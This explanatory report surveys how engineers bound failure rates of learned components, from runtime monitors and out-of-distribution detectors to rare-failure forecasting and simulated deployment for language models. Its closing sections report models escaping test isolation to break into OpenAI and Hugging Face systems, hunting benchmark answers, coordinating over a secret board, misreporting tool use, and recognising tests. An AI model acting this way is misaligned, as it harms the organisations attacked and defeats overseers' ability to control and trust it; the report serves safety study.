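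Learning the model from data doesn't avoid the problem. Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that such a model is safe, because errors can spread into decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that systems learn a simplified symbolic model alongside the predictive one, so that a prover can analyse it and engineers can measure how far it deviates. The proposal cites early results for some parts but is still a research agenda.

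Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that exaggerating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they become less safe. One example would be an aircraft that stops on an active taxiway every 15 steps.

### The British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas in the sources above is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

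In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since taken over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are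 secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the existing projects will run to completion.

ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the urgency of cyber defence. Software also suits proofs better, because a program's behaviour is much easier to define than a pedestrian's. In an earlier US military programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. If the eight projects succeed, they will provide evidence for proofs about code, but little evidence about whether anyone can model a street well enough to guarantee a car's safety.

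### What engineers still have to check

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people will need to audit these carefully. Today, the specs and assumptions are often hard to find. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems and labelled them by subject. Of the labels, 54 percent concerned the mathematical model and 8.5 percent concerned sensors and perception. Assumptions about the neural networks themselves were also rare, and many safety guarantees held only from certain starting states.

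Engineers can test a clearly stated assumption. The safety guarantee in one surveyed paper holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which an operator can check against the sensor's records. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could measure whether wind or a wet surface ever moves it in a way that the model excludes. They would still be generalizing from a limited number of runs, but about a few physical quantities instead of every image a camera might record. After the proof, the remaining doubt is about whether the environment model and the specification are correct, rather than about untested inputs.

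## How can a system cope with conditions nobody anticipated?

Engineers can't foresee every way the assumptions behind a test or a proof might fail. But they can have a monitor check for danger while the system runs, and a simpler controller take over if the monitor detects any. This approach, called runtime assurance, also works when the unreliable part is a person.

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system reacted to the coming collision, so it did not need to identify the cause of the dive.

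### A simple controller in reserve

In the general scheme that Hobbs and colleagues set out, a primary controller normally operates the vehicle. It may be a person or a learned component, and it need not be fully verified. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands, and a backup controller overrides those commands when necessary. The backup only has to keep the vehicle safe, so it can be simple enough to verify. Developers can also retrain the primary controller without verifying the backup again.

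The monitor has to act well before the vehicle reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which a controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. For a car that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake with deceleration a, the safe distances are

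d ≥ v² / 2a

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. The learned component can control the car freely until it gets close to that distance from an obstacle, and then the backup brakes. For more complicated vehicles, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and intervene while the manoeuvre still works.

This is the best protection against surprises, because the monitor doesn't have to recognise their cause. But it still depends on a model of the vehicle. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes 25 will act too late. Engineers have also tested the approach in flight. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 test of a collision-avoidance neural network with runtime assurance.

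### When the position itself is wrong

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives two reasons why a taxiing aircraft might stray too far from the centreline. The controller may malfunction and steer away from it, or something may hide the painted markings. If the controller malfunctions, a monitor with access to the true position can intervene before the aircraft reaches the 2 m limit that Asaadi and colleagues used. If the markings are hidden, the camera network may wrongly estimate that the aircraft is on the line, and a monitor that relies on the same estimate will miss the deviation.

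Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated this kind of failure in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. They trained a camera network on clear morning images and let an aircraft taxi 20 times. In every run, it started to rain after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

An independent position sensor would solve much of this problem. Without one, engineers must look for indirect signs that an estimate is wrong. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a proof. Its example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its sonar doesn't miss obstacles. A strong current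 or murky water could break these assumptions.

Each monitor would estimate the probability that its assumption holds, and a formula would combine the probabilities for the assumptions that currently matter. For example, an error in the distance to an obstacle is irrelevant when the vehicle has detected none. If four relevant assumptions each hold with a probability of 99 percent, all four hold with a probability of at least 96 percent. Ruchkin and colleagues had not yet measured how well this works. They point out that the true distances are unavailable during operation, so the monitors have to estimate those too.

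### Scoring how unfamiliar an input looks

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Unfamiliar conditions prevent anyone from guaranteeing a failure rate below some limit ε, and a detector that reliably caught unfamiliar inputs would lower that limit.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews many such scores. Some measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Others use a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, which usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. A simpler score uses the component's own uncertainty, so the monitor raises an alarm if a classifier gives even its top label a low probability. But a network often gives one label a high probability even for inputs it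 has never learned to handle. Comparing several networks gives a better estimate of uncertainty, though Hodge and colleagues consider this insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

Wherever the developers put the threshold, they trade missed hazards against false alarms. Suppose a car's monitor checks the camera once a second, and one check in 100,000 involves a hazard. Familiar inputs have an average score of 0 and hazardous ones an average of 4, and both vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A million checks, or about 278 hours of driving, would then give these results:

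| Alarm threshold | Hazards caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 22,750 | 99.96% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 1,350 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 32 | 86% |

At a threshold of 2, the monitor correctly classifies nearly 98 percent of both familiar inputs and hazards, but it raises 82 false alarms an hour. Familiar inputs are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces far more alarms than the hazards do. At a threshold of 4, the monitor misses half the hazards, and most of its alarms are still false.

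Developers could require three alarms in a row. If the errors on successive checks were independent, a threshold of 2 would then give about 12 false alarms in a million checks and still catch 93 percent of hazards that last three seconds. But errors on successive images are correlated, so one false alarm will often follow another.

How serious a false alarm is depends on how the system responds to it. Slowing slightly 82 times an hour would be annoying, but emergency braking that often would be dangerous. Hodge and colleagues consider missed hazards more important than false alarms in a safety-critical system, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system and make operators distrust it.

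An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm, even though the ceiling's color has nothing to do with the task. They would like detectors to ignore such differences, but that requires knowing which features matter for safety.

### Why no detector can recognise everything new

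Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no amount of familiar data can guarantee that a learning program will recognise anything else as unfamiliar. They call detection learnable if a program that sees only familiar examples gets closer to the best detector available to it as it sees more of them, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar conditions under consideration. If all combinations are allowed, no program can do this unless it has only one detector to choose from.

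The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. A grey, blurred image might show ordinary mist, which is in the training data, or smoke, which isn't. The best detector raises an alarm at such images if smoke is common where the system is used, but accepts them if smoke is very rare. The training data are the same in both cases, so the program can't learn from them which detector to choose.

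Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for cases without overlap, under some conditions on the detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove those conditions and let the program request as many examples as it needs in each case. Detection remains impossible in general, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

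Garov and Chaudhuri's results are more encouraging when every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar one. It will raise many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. For images, filling that region may take an enormous number of examples, for the same reason that covering all inputs with tests does. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results when the probabilities of inputs change smoothly enough from one input to the next.

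The theorems don't show that a particular detector will fail at a particular airport. Fang and colleagues expect detection to be possible when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. The hard cases are inputs that look familiar but mean something different. Hodge and colleagues describe a method that detected such images with over 90 percent accuracy, but researchers had first given it the names of the unfamiliar classes, which they couldn't do for a hazard nobody had anticipated.

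### Setting the threshold with past failures

Conformal prediction bounds how often the monitor misses a failure, even when the quality of its unfamiliarity score is unknown. Suppose developers have recorded the score at the moment the camera's estimate became unacceptably wrong in each of 99 independent runs. If the next failure comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the recorded scores. The developers set the threshold at the fifth-lowest recorded score. The monitor then misses the next failure only if that failure's score is among the five lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 5 percent.

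The same reasoning can put a margin around the component's answer. If developers rank 99 past position errors and use the 95th smallest as the margin, the next true position has a 95 percent probability of lying within that margin of the component's answer. This is called a coverage guarantee. It assumes only that past and future cases come from the same conditions, and it holds for any distribution of the errors and any network design.

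A poor score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the monitor less useful. If the score had no connection with failures, a threshold that caught 95 percent of them would also raise an alarm on 95 percent of good estimates. The guarantee is also an average over all failures. If fog causes 3 percent of failures, a monitor could miss every failure caused by fog and still catch 95 percent overall.

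Sinha and colleagues adapted the method to whole journeys. To get independent cases, they used only the first failure in each run. Their bound is

probability of a missed failure ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is the miss rate the developers choose, n is the number of recorded failures, and TV is the total variation distance between failures in the recorded conditions and failures in use. With δ = 5 percent, n = 99 and unchanged conditions, the bound is 6 percent. If the conditions change so that TV is 0.3, it rises to 36 percent. If the new failures look completely different, TV is 1 and the bound allows the monitor to miss every one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can put a tight limit on TV without further assumptions.

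The method therefore suits changes that developers expect. An airline that wants to use an American-trained system in Europe could make trial runs there and recalibrate the monitor. In their taxiing simulator, Sinha and colleagues needed far fewer samples to recalibrate the monitor than to retrain the camera network, and they report few false alarms. Very low miss rates remain impractical, however. To set an overall miss rate of one in a billion, developers would need about a billion recorded failures; with fewer, the monitor would raise an alarm every time.

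### A learned monitor for speed signs

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to judge whether conditions were good enough for an existing speed-sign classifier. The classifier was 98 percent accurate on 4,110 clean test images. The researchers added five levels of haze and five levels of blur (each including none) in every combination, which gave 25 sets and 102,750 images. They then sorted the sets by the classifier's accuracy:

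| Classifier's accuracy on the set | Number of sets | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit the top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over to a person |

A second neural network learned to assign single images to these three levels. It classified 92 percent of 20,550 test images correctly. Always choosing "drive normally" would have scored 60 percent, so the monitor had learned to recognise bad conditions. It still misclassified about 1,600 images, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those errors were dangerous.

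The monitor can also correctly report normal conditions while the classifier misreads up to 30 percent of the signs, because every image in a set has the same label. The researchers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them, so most test images had other versions of the same photograph in the training data. The test contained only haze and blur, and a different condition, such as snow on a sign, could make both the classifier and the monitor fail. Vardal and colleagues call these experiments initial and plan more realistic ones. They also warn that too many false alarms could lead people to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

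This monitor is itself a learned component with a score on a fixed test set, so that score also gives limited assurance. Suppose a classifier fails once in 10,000 inputs and its monitor misses one failure in 100. Together they let through one failure in a million inputs. To support that miss rate with 95 percent confidence, testers need the monitor to catch about 300 classifier failures without missing any. Collecting 300 natural failures takes about 3 million inputs, as many as testing the combined system directly. Developers can generate failures faster in a simulator, but then the miss rate applies to simulated failures. The monitor may still make the car much safer, but it doesn't make the improvement easier to demonstrate.

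Hodge and colleagues found similar weaknesses across the field. Some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. Few standard benchmarks exist outside image analysis, and very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, let alone its worst-case time. The car approaching a wall at 20 m/s would travel another 10 metres while a monitor took half a second to run.

### When stopping is not safe

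Even a perfect alarm helps only if the system has a safe action to take. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle engineers chose in advance. Spacecraft can use safe orbits similarly. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier designs for assuming that a fallback, such as handing control to a person, is always safe. The F-16 lost more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and an inattentive person may need longer than that to understand what is happening.

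In one of Sinha and colleagues' simulations, a drone has to cross a busy road. If its camera fails, it can land safely on either side but not on the road, so their controller plans an emergency landing at every step. The drone slows as it approaches the road and crosses only when it has a plan for reaching the far side without the camera. A comparison controller looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed, and the drone came down on the road.

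This planning makes the drone fly more slowly even when its camera works. It also requires information that stays reliable when the camera fails, such as the drone's speed and orientation. If engineers can't find a safe fallback for part of a route, they have to either exclude that part from the operational design domain or rely on the learned component there without a backup.

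## Does the argument apply to language models and AI agents?

The sample-size arithmetic applies to language models unchanged. If a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the zero-failure bound puts its failure rate below about 0.3 percent, which still allows 3 million failures in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that fails on one prompt in 100,000 has a 99 percent chance of passing a 1,000-prompt test, but would fail about 10,000 times in a billion uses.

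The rest of the argument is harder to apply to language models and AI agents. A neural network for aircraft taxiing receives pictures of a runway, but a language model accepts any text, and there are far too many possible prompts to check, even with only ten tokens each. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may take hundreds of steps to finish one task.

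### Accuracy on a test and accuracy beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. In ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

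Suppose a model always gets the same 800 of 1,000 questions right and the other 200 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, and repeating the test would give the same result. If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, and only more questions would reduce that margin.

Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, a standard statistical technique, to estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in the results comes from. NIST presents this as an expansion of current evaluation practice. It gives buyers a more realistic margin of error, but generalised accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test, so a good estimate for all medical exam questions doesn't show how a model will respond to a worried parent who describes a rash.

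### A prompt that passes once may fail later

Language models usually pick each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, so one safe answer to a prompt doesn't guarantee another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. One request was for a deceptive email to obtain people's banking details. Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the likeliest next token. It then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, and another model judged whether they were harmful.

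| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling matters in deployment because 10,000 different people may each ask the same question. Two of the models also had the same score in the single-answer test but differed by ten points after repeated sampling.

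The judge's errors may account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63 percent of the requests at least one answer marked harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. This is the oracle problem from software testing, and it gets worse as failures get rarer.

### What counts as a failure?

The taxiway requirement specified a measurable distance, 8 metres. A requirement such as "never give useful help with a dangerous substance" doesn't specify a measurable quantity, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Jones and colleagues used three. They calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, calculated the probability of a revealing keyword within that sentence, or sampled whole answers and counted those that contained the keyword. Checking for the exact sentence takes little compute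 but misses the same instructions in other words. Counting keywords catches more wordings, but it could also count an answer that mentions the keyword and gives no help.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests a more flexible definition. To define "the model writes buggy code", engineers could ask GPT-4 whether the code contains any bugs and count every "yes". That makes the requirement exact, but a proof or a failure rate would then be about GPT-4's answers, which may be wrong.

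### Longer tasks and persistent users

Small risks add up over a long task. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step has a 3 percent chance of making at least one in a 300-step task. A record of 10,000 steps without a mistake covers only 33 such tasks and puts an upper bound of about 9 percent on the failure rate per task. The steps also depend on each other. An agent that deletes the wrong file at step 20 faces a different situation at step 21, much as TaxiNet's first error made its second one dangerous.

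Users can make a harmful answer more likely by resubmitting a prompt. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one, 700 attempts give about an even chance of getting at least one. Rewording the prompt can raise the chance far more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 versions of each request, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about demeaning someone, the most effective version raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000, which reduces the average number of attempts needed from about 7 million to about 700.

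The highest of 25 estimates is high partly by luck, so choosing it exaggerates such differences. But when Angell and colleagues sampled answers to the versions with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. The failure probability per demand therefore depends on who makes the demands, and a bound from ordinary users' prompts does not cover someone who searches for a failure.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

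Since developers can't test billions of prompts, Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the worst ones from a small sample. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the probability of a particular sentence without waiting for the model to write it. Even a prompt that passes the test can therefore have an elicitation probability, such as one in a million, that researchers can use in the forecast.

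Write that probability as 10⁻ᵏ. Among the riskiest prompts, k tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, which means probabilities of 0.2 and 1.7 percent. In Jones and colleagues' version, the score

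ψ = −log(−log p)

rises along a straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested a method for predicting rare failures from a small sample of prompts. The tests used Anthropic's Claude models and requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 was to elicit such information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had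 an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates matter more because they give a developer false confidence.

The exact sentence is an artificial target, so Jones and colleagues also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest prompt would elicit such instructions more than half the time.

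A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the sample. In the example above, if the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a probability of 4 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7 to 0.4 percent. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would require generating the billion prompts.

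They also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same mix, and that attackers don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which fine-tunes models to make their rare failures easier to forecast, included an experiment in which the mix of prompt types changed. The training still improved the forecasts by a similar factor, but the forecasts' absolute error was higher than when the mix stayed the same. The researchers had trained on samples of the mix they expected, so the experiment doesn't cover an unforeseen change.

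### Estimating an event that never appears

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler event, in which a small language model given a random string of tokens ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. Because the event was simple, they could check their estimates against the true probabilities, which they found by running each model 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

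Importance sampling, which engineers also use for driving simulations, did best, but it fails if its search finds no input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which works without such an input. The method records the network's internal state just before the output in n ordinary runs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial states, or more than 4 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the token.

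A thought experiment in the paper shows why this could be worth pursuing. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code that nobody can reverse), no feasible search could find an input that produces a given output. But the output would behave like a random number, so the probability of any given output would be easy to calculate.

The methods' ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored them. Before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know for a real failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero, which would seriously mislead a safety assessor. Activation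 extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. It can split a one-in-a-billion event into nine stages, each passed by one case in ten. At each stage, the program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold for the next stage. Its estimates were closer to the truth overall than those of the older extrapolation method, although they scattered more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate.

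All of this work studied single-token events in models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long texts or actions in the world.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from ordinary chat models. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They checked their results against 10,000 plain samples, which is too few to confirm their smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack. So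 far, they have tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason step by step.

They also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results. But there were only about twice as many unseen prompts as measured ones, and a random split put versions of the same requests in both groups. This was much easier than forecasting a year of real use.

### Replaying real conversations

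OpenAI can test an unreleased model on messages people have already sent to ChatGPT, so it doesn't have to invent prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After the release, OpenAI can run the same check on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

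The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the existing test includes. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

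For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation, mostly because many rates hardly changed. Where the rates did change, the simulation forecast better in eight of 11 categories. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

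Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that users' prompts changed fairly little between versions of the same chatbot. OpenAI warns that a new tool or a major product change could change prompts more.

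OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. Outsiders face a further limit because OpenAI's conversations are private. When the company used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

For agents, a replay also has to reproduce the files and websites the agent acts on. OpenAI uses another language model to imitate the tools' responses. Once that model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool use, a program used to distinguish simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. OpenAI then used GPT-5.5 to replay 120,000 runs by its employees' coding agents, and found more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI says results from such simulations have already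 influenced its safety measures and deployment decisions.

### One model auditing another

People can't read a million replies or think up 100,000 situations, so researchers use language models for both. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a company might give a sales or medical assistant. They also had it write two-choice questions with one bad option, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down, so they could look for instructions that made a model choose that option. The forecasts for the riskiest instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no instructions in the sample had made the bad option more likely than not. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

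How much such an audit finds depends on which model writes the tests. With a fixed budget, an auditor can buy many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Sonnet. They picked the model that would find the riskier prompt 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent if they had always picked whichever model was more often the better choice. Where the choice changed the result more than a hundredfold, they were right 79 percent of the time.

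OpenAI's automated audit searches replayed conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The company reports that it would have caught calculator hacking before release, and that this was the only new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed. Catching one case out of one is weak evidence, because an audit that misses 95 percent of new misbehaviours would still do this 5 percent of the time. The researchers also already knew about calculator hacking. If audits before and after release have the same blind spots, the count will leave out any misbehaviour that neither can recognise. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the behaviours themselves. Using conversation alone, their auditor succeeded in only about a third of its runs.

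### When a model recognises a test

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which is a new problem that camera networks do not have. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use. The model labelled as tests almost 100 percent of conversations from several traditional tests, 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

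These figures measure how recognisable the tests are, not how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises one. But any such change would bias the test results, and more tests of the same kind would reduce only the random error, not the bias. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 percent of 10,000 test prompts. Only the remaining 100 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so a perfect score supports an upper bound on its ordinary failure rate of about 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

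Replayed conversations reduce this problem for common behaviours. For catastrophic ones, Wu and Hilton suggest defining an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. Developers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over that distribution, including on inputs the model would classify as real use. This would require rare-event estimates for models far larger than the four-layer ones in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

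### Agents that left the test environment

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's internal tests of several models' hacking skills caused harm outside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

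The evaluators wanted to measure what the models could do inside an isolated environment, but they were wrong to assume the environment was isolated. The models exploited weaknesses in infrastructure that the tests shared with other work, and a list of test tasks would not normally include that infrastructure. A safety case for running such a test would need evidence about the isolation as well as the model.

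A task score would also have been a poor guide to what the models were doing. According to Fortune (2026), they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test called ExploitGym. If an agent finds an answer that way, a score that counts only solved tasks goes up. Fortune's explanation of the models' aims appeared four weeks before the detailed reports, so it is less certain than the record of what the models did.

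The models also worked together. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), their report focuses on how the agents used a secret messaging board to coordinate the attack. Testing each agent alone could not have shown this coordination.

The evaluators had not planned for the break-in, but there were earlier signs of it. The behaviour behind it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A monitor would therefore have helped only if somebody had responded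 to its alerts.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case. If it is right, the models were more dangerous in the test than they would have been in use, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same. OpenAI plans tighter confinement, regular security tests of its research systems and closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act. That monitoring depends on the reasoning staying readable, and OpenAI warns in its work on replayed conversations that future models may leave out key steps or learn to hide their intentions.

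## How do safety cases and certification weigh test results?

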